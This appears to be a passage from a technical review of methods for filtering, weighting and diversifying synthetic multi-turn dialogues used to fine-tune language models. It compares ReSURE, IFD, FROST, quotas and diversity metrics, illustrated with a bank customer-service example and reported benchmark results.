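Du, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *ReSURE*, worked with multi-turn dialogues and kept all of them. ReSURE lowers a dialogue's weight in the training loss when the student finds it unusually hard to predict. Later turns are usually harder, so it groups dialogues by their number of turns and keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the loss for each group. This way, a long complaint competes only with other long dialogues. The threshold is τ = μ + σ. A dialogue with a loss ℓ above it gets the weight

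w = max(ε, exp(−(ℓ − τ) / τ)),

and all others keep a weight of 1. The floor ε is the 5th percentile of the weights in the current batch.

Suppose the three-turn bank dialogues have a mean loss of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the threshold is 1.5. Ignoring the floor, a dialogue with a loss of 1.8 gets a weight of 0.82, and one with a loss of 3.0 gets 0.37. Dialogues above the threshold don't update the averages, so a run of bad ones can't raise the threshold. The team computed the initial averages from 640 high-quality dialogues.

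IFD keeps examples that are hard to predict, after adjusting for how hard the answer is to predict on its own, whereas ReSURE suppresses the hardest examples. Neither method checks whether a reply is true.

Du and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on six datasets and tested it on MT-Bench and an extended version, MT-Bench-Ext, with GPT-4 grading its replies out of 10. Before training, the model scored 7.13 on MT-Bench and 6.64 on MT-Bench-Ext.

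| Training data | Source | MT-Bench, ordinary training | MT-Bench, ReSURE | MT-Bench-Ext, ordinary training | MT-Bench-Ext, ReSURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2Lingual | Generated | 7.21 | 7.16 | 6.65 | 6.71 |
| ChatAlpaca | Generated | 6.97 | 7.29 | 5.99 | 6.76 |
| UltraChat | Generated | 6.68 | 7.32 | 6.22 | 6.76 |
| ShareGPT | Real users and ChatGPT | 6.08 | 7.83 | 5.80 | 6.83 |
| WildChat | Real users and ChatGPT | 7.14 | 7.21 | 6.74 | 6.72 |
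| OpenAssistant | Human volunteers | 6.20 | 7.26 | 5.48 | 6.83 |

Ordinary training often made the student worse, and ReSURE mostly prevented this. On the three generated datasets, students trained with ReSURE beat the untrained model by only 0.03 to 0.19 points. Three research assistants rated replies to a small sample of conversations. They gave ReSURE 3.66 out of 4 overall, compared with 2.98 for ordinary training and 3.04 for the untrained model.

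But the weights may explain less than half of the gap between ReSURE and ordinary training. Du and colleagues also ran ReSURE without the loss statistics, so that every dialogue counted equally, and kept the other settings the same. On MT-Bench-Ext, the score fell only from 6.76 to 6.70. These figures match the ChatAlpaca runs, where ordinary training scored 5.99. The weights would then explain 0.06 points of the 0.77-point gap, and some other difference in the training setup would explain the rest. On MT-Bench, the weights would explain 0.10 points of a 0.32-point gap.

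### Filtering compared with down-weighting

Du and colleagues also compared ReSURE with a filter that used a reward model to keep the top 75% of dialogues.

| Method | MT-Bench | MT-Bench-Ext |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| Ordinary training after filtering | 7.15 | 6.68 |
| ReSURE | 7.29 | 6.76 |
| ReSURE after filtering | 7.58 | 7.35 |

The combination did best, which makes sense if the two steps remove different faults. A reward model can reject a rude or unhelpful reply that the student finds easy to predict, whereas ReSURE would leave that reply at full weight. Du and colleagues did not train a student on a random 75% of the data, so the filter's gain may come partly from using less data. They also used only one random seed.

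Down-weighting suspicious dialogues keeps more of the data than discarding them. Suppose 1,600 of the bank's 10,000 dialogues look unreliable. Discarding them leaves 8,400. Giving each a weight of 0.5 leaves an effective sample size of 9,200² / 8,800, or about 9,600, using the definition in the bound from Verma and colleagues. If half of the suspicious dialogues are rare but correct complaints, the student still learns something from them. If nearly all are wrong, it learns their errors, and a filter would be better.

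Filtering before training also produces a smaller dataset that people can inspect and that takes less compute to train on, whereas ReSURE processes every dialogue in every pass.

### Costs, and what carries over to a new student

All of these methods except ZIP need a model that returns probabilities or gradients for a given text. A developer who fine-tunes through a company's service usually can't get these from the student, but can still compute IFD with a small open model. The original IFD method also trains the student briefly on 1,000 examples before scoring. For a dialogue, IFD requires scoring every reply twice, with and without the conversation before it.

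FROST takes less extra compute than a full comparison of gradients because it uses only one layer. It slowed training by 6.8% on images and 5.7% on advertising data. Its larger drawback is that it needs real data, as does the weighting method from Verma and colleagues. A small real set can also be unbalanced. If the bank has 300 real conversations and only five are complaints, the average gradient mostly reflects routine questions, and FROST may drop useful complaints because their gradients point in a different direction.

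IFD scores carry over only partly from one student model to another, as the small overlap between GPT-2 and Llama 2 showed. Tu and colleagues reused subsets chosen with small models to train larger ones from the same family. Their method trains the model on one example at a time and discards the examples that change its last layers most. When trained on half of the maths data, Gemma 2 9B scored 75.7% with subsets chosen using the 2B model, against 74.7% with random ones. Llama 2 70B scored 78.8% with subsets chosen using the 7B model, against 78.4% with random ones. These gains are small enough to be due to chance.

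FROST and ReSURE make their decisions during training, so they leave no filtered dataset to reuse, and each new student needs a new run. Their settings may not carry over either. Wu and colleagues kept the same thresholds for images and SQL but changed them for advertising, and ReSURE worked less well with Qwen2.5 7B. For IFD, the developer can score 1,000 dialogues with both the old and new students and count how many pass the filter with both. If the overlap is small, rescoring the whole pool is worthwhile.

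## Raising quality without losing diversity

Filtering by quality can leave too few dialogues of some kinds, as it did with the bank's complaints. A developer can limit this by comparing each dialogue only with others of its kind, or by considering how much it adds to those already chosen. Both methods slightly lower the average quality score.

### What a single threshold removes

Suppose the bank's pool has 7,000 common dialogues, 2,500 less common ones and 500 rare ones. A judge model's scores are normally distributed within each group, with means of 8, 7 and 6 and a standard deviation of 1. The developer can keep every dialogue that scores above 8, or keep the same total by taking the top 39% of each group.

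| Group | Pool | Score above 8 | Top 39% of each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common (mean 8) | 7,000 | 3,500 | 2,736 |
| Less common (mean 7) | 2,500 | 397 | 977 |
| Rare (mean 6) | 500 | 11 | 195 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,908 | 3,908 |
| Mean score | 7.65 | 8.77 | 8.63 |

The threshold of 8 is the mean score of the common dialogues, so half of them pass. It is two standard deviations above the mean of the rare dialogues, so only 2.3% of those pass, and their share of the data falls from 5% to 0.3%. Taking the same fraction of each group instead lowers the average score by 0.14 points but keeps almost 18 times as many rare dialogues. A threshold of 9 would leave about 1,111 common dialogues, 57 less common ones and probably at most one rare one.

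The equal-share rule accepts rare dialogues that score 6.3 and rejects common ones that score 8.2. Whether this is worthwhile depends on why the rare group scores lower. If the generator writes fraud cases less well than balance enquiries, the rule puts weak examples into the training data. But the judge may be scoring unusual conversations too low, for instance because they end untidily. If the true mean is 8 in every group and the gaps are all judge bias, the equal-share rule also gives higher true average quality, 8.98 against 8.88 with the threshold. The bank's staff could check for this bias by rating 50 dialogues from each group without seeing the judge's scores.

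### Measures of diversity

The average score doesn't reveal the loss of the rare group, so the developer needs a separate measure. The common ones each miss something.

| Measure | What it calculates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the expected situations that appear at least once | How many examples each situation has |
| Effective number of groups | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is group *i*'s share of the data | Variety within a group |
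| Mean pairwise distance | Average of 1 minus the cosine similarity, over all pairs of embeddings | The loss of a small group |
| Distinct-n | Unique n-grams divided by all n-grams | Meaning, and the difference between varied and garbled text |
| Self-BLEU | Average word overlap between each text and all the others (lower is more diverse) | Meaning, as with distinct-n |
| Number of clusters | Groups that an algorithm finds among the embeddings | How stable those groups are |
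| Distance from real data | How much the generated and real distributions differ | Anything absent from the real sample |

In the bank example, coverage is 100% before and after the threshold, since 11 rare dialogues are enough to count the group as present. The effective number of groups is more informative. It equals 3 when three groups are the same size and 1 when only one remains. It is 2.1 for the pool, 1.4 after the threshold and 2.1 after keeping the same share of each group. The Vendi score applies the same idea to unlabeled data, using the similarity between every pair of items.

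Mean pairwise distance depends mainly on the largest groups. If dialogues in the same group are identical (distance 0) and dialogues in different groups have nothing in common (distance 1), the threshold lowers the measure from 0.445 to 0.188. Deleting the last 11 rare dialogues as well would lower it only to 0.183.

Mean pairwise distance can also fail to separate datasets that look different to a reader. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compared human and language-model answers to single questions. The models' answers were about three times as long and overlapped more in wording. On a scale based on Self-BLEU, where higher means more diverse, they scored 79.6 and the human answers scored 89.2. The gap in mean pairwise distance was much smaller, with 0.951 for the models and 0.971 for people.

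Cluster counts can vary a lot by chance. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) had GPT-5 mini write 1,000 ideas for sustainable packaging with the same simple prompt each time. Three repeats of the experiment gave 2, 14 and 17 clusters.

All of these measures except the last compare a dataset only with itself, so they can't distinguish useful from irrelevant variety. A reference set of real data helps, but *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025) warns that collecting one takes time and may introduce biases.

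### Variety that moves away from real data

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* why the comparison with real data matters. For training data, they generated five-sentence stories and questions and answers about long documents, each at seven levels of diversity. They lowered the diversity of the questions by replacing some with paraphrases of others, and varied the diversity of the stories by changing the number of topics in the prompts. They measured diversity as the share of distinct 5-grams and tested the student models by their loss on real examples.

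More diverse data generally gave a lower loss on both tasks, but never as low as the same amount of real data did. This held even at the higher diversity settings, where the generated stories were more diverse than the real ones. The generated stories differed a lot from the real ones, for example in length. Their KL divergence from the real data (0 means identical distributions) was 2.45 at the lowest diversity and 3.02 at the highest, while for the questions it stayed near 0.01. So part of the stories' diversity, as measured by distinct-5, was distance from the real data.

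Zhu and colleagues also added generated examples to a small real set. With about 2,200 real questions, the extra data helped, although the student with 1 billion parameters got worse again once 80% of its data was generated. For that student, the less diverse generated data helped more. With 2,000 real stories, the loss rose as the generated share grew. Neither task involves dialogue, but a bank with even 200 real conversations could make the same check by comparing their length, topics and wording with those of the filtered set.

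### Weighing quality against distance

One way to select for both is to choose dialogues one at a time and give each remaining candidate a value:

value(d) = λ · q(d) + (1 − λ) · min [1 − cos(e(d), e(d′))].

q is the quality score, rescaled from 0 to 1, and e is the dialogue's embedding. The minimum is over every dialogue d′ already chosen, so the second term is the distance to the nearest one. The developer adds the candidate with the highest value, recalculates the distances and repeats until the set is large enough. With λ = 1 this is the same as ranking by quality, and with λ = 0 quality has no effect. The clustering step in Multi-turn Dialogue Selection uses a similar formula, with typicality in place of quality.

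A weighted sum can reward a bad dialogue for being strange. In this invented example, λ is 0.5.

| Candidate | Quality | Distance | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished copy of a balance enquiry | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.05 |
| Good complaint about a frozen account | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.550 | 0.24 |
| Garbled conversation | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.575 | 0.19 |

Adding the two numbers ranks the garbled conversation first, while multiplying them ranks the complaint first, because a candidate then has to do reasonably well on both. Lingo and Chhajer multiply for this reason. They subtract the generator's own guess at how predictable an idea is from one, then multiply the result by the idea's distance from the nearest accepted idea, so their score measures surprise, not quality. They note that a sum may suit domains where new twists on familiar ideas are welcome. A developer who prefers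 the sum can first discard every candidate below a minimum quality.

As the chosen set grows, the remaining candidates have closer neighbours in it, so the distance term shrinks and later picks depend more on quality. When Lingo and Chhajer prompted the generator repeatedly without filtering, the average distance of new ideas from earlier ones fell from 1.0 to about 0.2 within 60 batches of five.

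### Quotas

A quota works like the equal-share rule in the bank example. The developer groups the dialogues by label or cluster, sets the number of places for each group, and fills them with the group's highest-scoring dialogues. This requires no pairwise distances or λ, and anyone can see how many places each group has.

Each group's share of the selected dialogues doesn't have to match its share of the pool, which only reflects what the generator tends to write. If the bank's call records show that 20% of customers are complaining, the developer can make complaints 20% of the selection. Near-copies within a group can still both be selected, so duplicate removal should come first.

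A minimum score stops a quota from admitting very weak dialogues. With a minimum of 7 in the bank example, only 79 rare dialogues qualify for the 195 places. If the other 116 places go to common dialogues, the average score is 8.68, between the averages for the two earlier rules. The developer can also use the shortfall to work out how many more rare dialogues to generate.

The groups have to be fairly broad. Lingo and Chhajer let the generator name its own categories, and it produced 707 labels for 950 ideas. With an average of about 1.3 ideas per label, nearly every category looked underrepresented, so the labels gave little guidance on what to generate next.

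### Quality, diversity and unfamiliar tests

*SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of these strategies, and it uses mathematics problems. Gemma 2 27B wrote new problems based on 7,500 existing ones, and the student, Gemma 2 9B, tried each problem 16 times. *SPARQ* kept problems that the student solved between 10% and 90% of the time, and defined quality as one minus that solve rate, so harder problems counted as better. Another model listed the skills each problem needed, such as algebra or polynomial factoring, and *SPARQ* measured diversity by counting these skills.

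From about 150,000 usable problems, they built training sets of 4,096 to 32,768 in four ways:

- Quality: sample mostly problems that the student solves about 20% of the time.
- Diversity: choose combinations of skills that cover as many skills as possible, then sample within them.
- Both: choose the combinations in the same way, then take high-quality problems within each one. This works much like a quota.
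- Random: sample from the whole pool. This is a matched random subset.

On MATH, the test that the original problems came from, the combined method did best at almost every training set size and beat random selection by up to 3 points. A student trained on 32,768 problems chosen this way scored 45.5%, close to the 47% it reached with about 500,000 examples. Selecting for quality alone did better on MATH than selecting for diversity alone.

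The results differed on AIME, a harder competition that the original problems didn't come from. With 96 attempts per question, the student trained on the diverse set solved 25% of the questions at least once, compared with 19% for random selection. The combined set did about as well as the diverse one, and the set chosen for quality alone did worse. An AIME paper has only 15 questions, so unless the test covered many years, a six-point gap amounts to very few questions. The diverse set's advantage was also unclear below 16 attempts, so it may not help a bank's customer, who usually sees one reply.

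Using the same scores to steer generation worked less well. In another experiment, Havrilla and colleagues repeatedly built new problems from the best and most varied earlier ones. The training data had about 3,000 combinations of skills, against 2,000 for the simplest method, but the student scored 44% on MATH instead of 47%. They suspect the quality score is partly responsible, since hard problems are more likely to contain errors and a flawed problem tends to produce more flawed ones. The steered method also produced fewer usable examples. Filtering at the end limits the damage from flawed problems because no new problems are built from the examples it keeps.

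### Filtered subsets that only match the full set

Mehri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback*, compared a judge, a similarity rule and random selection on 10,000 single-turn requests and answers that GPT-4o mini had written. GPT-4o mini had also revised each answer, and it served as the judge by comparing the two versions. The judge filter kept the roughly 5,000 pairs whose revised answer was rated higher. The similarity rule added requests one at a time, accepting each only if its ROUGE-L score against every request already chosen was below a threshold.

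They trained Llama 3.1 8B on subsets of 1,000 to 8,000 examples and measured how often a judge model preferred its replies to GPT-4 Turbo's, after correcting for length.

| Training data | Examples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 10,000 | 43.96% |
| Judge filter | 4,000 | 42.64% |
| ROUGE-L filter | 8,000 | 42.43% |

Random subsets did worse than both filtered subsets, but neither filtered subset beat the full set. The gaps of 1.3 and 1.5 points are smaller than the full set's standard error of 1.74, so these results are not enough to rank the filtered subsets and the full set. They suggest that filtering with the judge could remove more than half of the data without much harm, which saves training time. The generated data was already fairly clean because every answer had been revised, so the filters had less to remove.

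The ROUGE-L thresholds ranged from 0.10 to 0.145, which is surprisingly strict, since two ten-word requests that share only two words in the same order score 0.20. The score may therefore differ from standard ROUGE-L, and developers shouldn't copy these thresholds without checking how it was computed.

### Varied style in generated dialogues

In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write multi-turn task conversations using only definitions of the customers' intents, then trained small models to identify the intent of each user message. They tested the models on real conversations from a trip-planning service and on a public dataset covering more than 20 domains.

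They varied the prompts by topic and style. Topic attributes set details such as the destination or the number of travellers, and style attributes described how the user writes, for example in formal questions, short keywords, slang or aggressive demands. They also tested a label filter, in which GPT-4.1 relabelled each user message. Each version started from 1,000 dialogues, and the table gives accuracy in percent.

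| Prompt | Travel, Llama 3.2 1B | Travel, DistilRoBERTa | Public, Llama 3.2 1B | Public, DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attributes | 66.0 | 63.4 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| No attributes, filtered | 68.8 | 66.1 | 76.8 | 80.8 |
| Topic only | 71.5 | 59.5 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
| Topic and style | 72.2 | 67.1 | 77.4 | 78.5 |
| Style only | 75.1 | 66.2 | 78.1 | 81.3 |

The filter added 1.3 to 2.8 points. In the project's larger datasets it removed 7% to 9% of the turns, and deleting so few at random would probably not have had this effect. But varying style without a filter scored 0.1 to 6.3 points higher than filtering in all four columns. Topic attributes helped Llama and hurt DistilRoBERTa. The table has one score per setting, so the smallest differences may be noise.

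A diversity score only partly predicted these results. On the travel data, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues computed G-Vendi, a version of the Vendi score that compares the gradients the examples produce in a model. It was 9.21 without attributes, 9.36 with topics, 9.46 with styles and 9.54 with both. DistilRoBERTa, the model they used to compute it, did best with the highest-scoring data, but it did worse with topics than with no attributes, even though topics had the higher score.

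In another experiment, they trained a classifier with only generated examples for two intents and human examples for all the others. Its average F1 score on those two intents was 0.38, compared with 0.84 when every intent had generated data. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise the generator's writing style instead of the intent, so it did poorly when real customers expressed those intents. A bank would create the same problem if it trained a classifier on real conversations for routine questions and generated ones for complaints.

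Filters can remove this variety. Slang and aggressive demands are likely to fail toxicity checks, and judges have biases about length and formatting. The developer should compare pass rates by style as well as by topic, and set quotas for style if the rates differ much. Rewriting messages afterwards to sound more human was usually less effective than asking for the style at the start, and one rewriting model changed the intent of 7.4% of messages.

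Even with varied prompts and filtering, Llama trained on the full generated datasets reached only 90.7% of the accuracy it got from human data on the travel conversations and 93.3% on the public ones. On the travel data, however, its macro F1 was higher with generated data than with human data (0.788 against 0.728), because the human set had fewer than 35 examples for each of four intents. Generated data can be especially useful for rare situations, but filtering with a single threshold tends to remove those examples.

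### Mixing generators

A developer can also add variety by using several generators. Schaffelder and Gatt measured diversity and also trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on answers to about 15,000 questions. The answers came from people, a single Llama model or four models of similar size. All the data was single-turn.

Students trained on answers from four generators predicted human-written answers better than students trained on answers from one. The smaller student improved at this after training on mixed data and got worse after training on one generator's data. Its preference for its own summaries fell from 0.258 before training to 0.159 with mixed data, slightly lower than the 0.193 with one generator. Banerjee and colleagues similarly suspected that using a single generator and a single judge was why their students soon stopped improving.

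But variety may not be the reason. In the one-generator condition, the 8-billion-parameter student was learning from its own output, because the generator was the same Llama model. The other three models may have helped simply by being different from the student. Schaffelder and Gatt also say they can't separate the effect of diversity from that of mixing models with different styles and safety training.

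Mixing wasn't always safer, either. When the 70-billion-parameter students were given harmful requests combined with jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, those trained on mixed data gave more replies that were both harmful and well written as the generators got larger. With data from a single generator, the number of such replies fell from small to medium generators. The researchers suggest that models that refuse in different ways may give the student conflicting signals.

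If a developer mixes generators, a judge that favours one of them can skew the filtered data towards it, so each generator should have its own quota.

### How much to discard

A stricter filter removes more faults but leaves less data. In Lingo and Chhajer's experiment, the filtering seems to have been too strict, though the results are hard to interpret. Their data consists of packaging ideas, writing prompts and exam questions, not dialogues.

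Their system, Dynamic Context Evolution, discards an idea if the generator guesses that another model would have a 10% or greater chance of writing it. It also discards an idea whose cosine similarity to any accepted one is 0.85 or more, and rewrites the prompt before each batch to steer the generator towards gaps. For packaging ideas, changing the similarity threshold had these effects on the 1,000 candidates:

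| Similarity threshold | Ideas kept | Late ideas that nearly copy early ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 869 | 0% |
| 0.85 | 950 | 0% |
| 0.90 | 994 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 999 | 2.5% |

They then trained a classifier to predict each item's category. On exam questions, the stricter threshold of 0.85 left 197 training examples in usable categories, and the classifier's F1 score was 1.2%. Relaxing the threshold to 0.90 raised the score to 44.9%, which they take as proof that the strict filter had left too little data, but the higher score covers only five categories. With five categories at both thresholds, the training set grew from 54 to 164 examples and the score rose from 12.7% to 44.9%.

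Loosening the filter can't explain all of this growth. The strict run had kept 919 of the 1,000 questions, so a looser filter could have recovered at most 81, yet the five categories gained 137 examples between the training and validation sets. Most of the increase must come from how the generator spread its questions over categories in the new run. The classifier needed enough examples per category, and the 919 varied questions were spread over too many small categories to provide them.

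Unfiltered questions did better still, with an F1 of 83.8%, but that score is also misleading because the test items came from the same generated data. A third of the late questions in the unfiltered set were near-copies of early ones, so the test probably included near-copies of training examples. For packaging ideas, relaxing the threshold lowered the score from 30.5% to 14.2%, but the number of categories also rose from 9 to 22.

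*CIRCLED*, a set of generated image-search conversations, shows how a diversity rule can change the mix of dialogues in a dataset. The user describes a change to an image at each turn, and the filter removes any session in which two descriptions have a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more. Earlier filters had removed searches that never succeeded, searches that needed only one turn and a few in which the results got much worse. The similarity rule removed 6,568 of the remaining 29,176 sessions, or 23%.

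Long sessions are more likely to fail because the rule checks every pair of turns. A two-turn session has one pair, and a six-turn session has 15. If each pair has a 5% chance of being too similar, 95% of the two-turn sessions pass but only 46% of the six-turn ones do. In the final dataset, 63% of sessions have two turns and only 5% have five or six. The sessions removed for repetition or worsening results averaged 3.5 turns, about one more than those kept. The four filters together also reduced the share of searches for general images, as opposed to clothing, from 42% to 35%. If long dialogues matter, the developer can set a separate threshold for each length or allow one repeated pair in a long session.

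The developer can choose a keep rate by experiment. For the bank, the developer could keep the best 75%, 50% and 25% of the pool, with the same quota for each group, and compare each set with a random subset of the same size and mix. If the filtered set beats the random one at 50% but loses to the full pool, the filter picks good dialogues but discards too many. The results need checking by group, because a rate that suits common dialogues can be too strict for rare ones. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the bank's threshold of 8 multiplies it by 1.4 for common dialogues and by 6.7 for rare ones.

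Generating more dialogues can be better than lowering the standard. To get 195 rare dialogues that score above 8, the bank would need about 8,600 rare candidates, since only 2.3% pass. At the price Banerjee and colleagues paid for their candidates, generating them would cost about 60 cents, though judging them would cost more. When so few candidates pass, however, the filter can end up selecting the judge's mistakes. If most rare dialogues deserve a 6, many that score above 8 do so because the judge overrated them.

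### Situations the generator never wrote

Generating more candidates helps only if the generator sometimes produces the dialogue the developer needs. Suppose one in 20,000 of the bank's generated dialogues has a customer who reveals halfway through that a caller is pressing them to move their savings. A pool of 10,000 has a 61% chance of containing none, in which case no score or quota can select one. Collecting 195 by chance would take about 3.9 million dialogues, and if the prompt makes such a conversation impossible, no number of candidates will be enough.

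*Beyond Mode Collapse* explains why language models leave such gaps. Prompting with different scenarios changes the topics, but the conversations tend to follow the same few patterns. In tutoring, for example, the model may use the same sequence of questions, hints and explanations whatever the student's problem is. Rewarding the model for high-scoring conversations can make this worse, because repeating the best pattern is the surest way to get a high reward.

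The project instead trained a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which samples each option in proportion to its reward. If three plans for a conversation have rewards of 6, 3 and 1, a GFlowNet learns to choose them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, whereas a model trained to maximise the reward learns to always choose the first. The reward measured how closely a plan resembled real conversations, so the GFlowNet still produced rare plans, though less often than common ones. A language model then wrote a message for each step of the plan.

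To test this, the project compared how often each type of message follows another in real and generated conversations. It measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the patterns are identical.

| Source of the conversation's structure | Tutoring | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra alone, with its best prompt | 0.367 | 0.067 |
| Planner trained to maximise the reward | 0.267 | 0.108 |
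| GFlowNet planner | 0.145 | 0.015 |
| Other real conversations | 0.063 | 0.003 |

The two planners had the same design and the same reward, so the gap between them comes from how they were trained. The comparison covers only the planned steps, and the project didn't test whether the written messages followed the plan. A classifier could also still easily distinguish the finished tutoring conversations from real ones.

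The GFlowNet needed real conversations for training, 2,500 for tutoring and 1,040 for emotional support. It also can't plan any type of message outside its list, which has 24 types for tutoring and nine for emotional support. A bank without such conversations can write the plans itself. Its staff can list the situations they deal with, such as a customer being pressed to move money, and the developer can prompt for each one. Counting the dialogues in the pool for each situation before any filtering then shows which situations need more.
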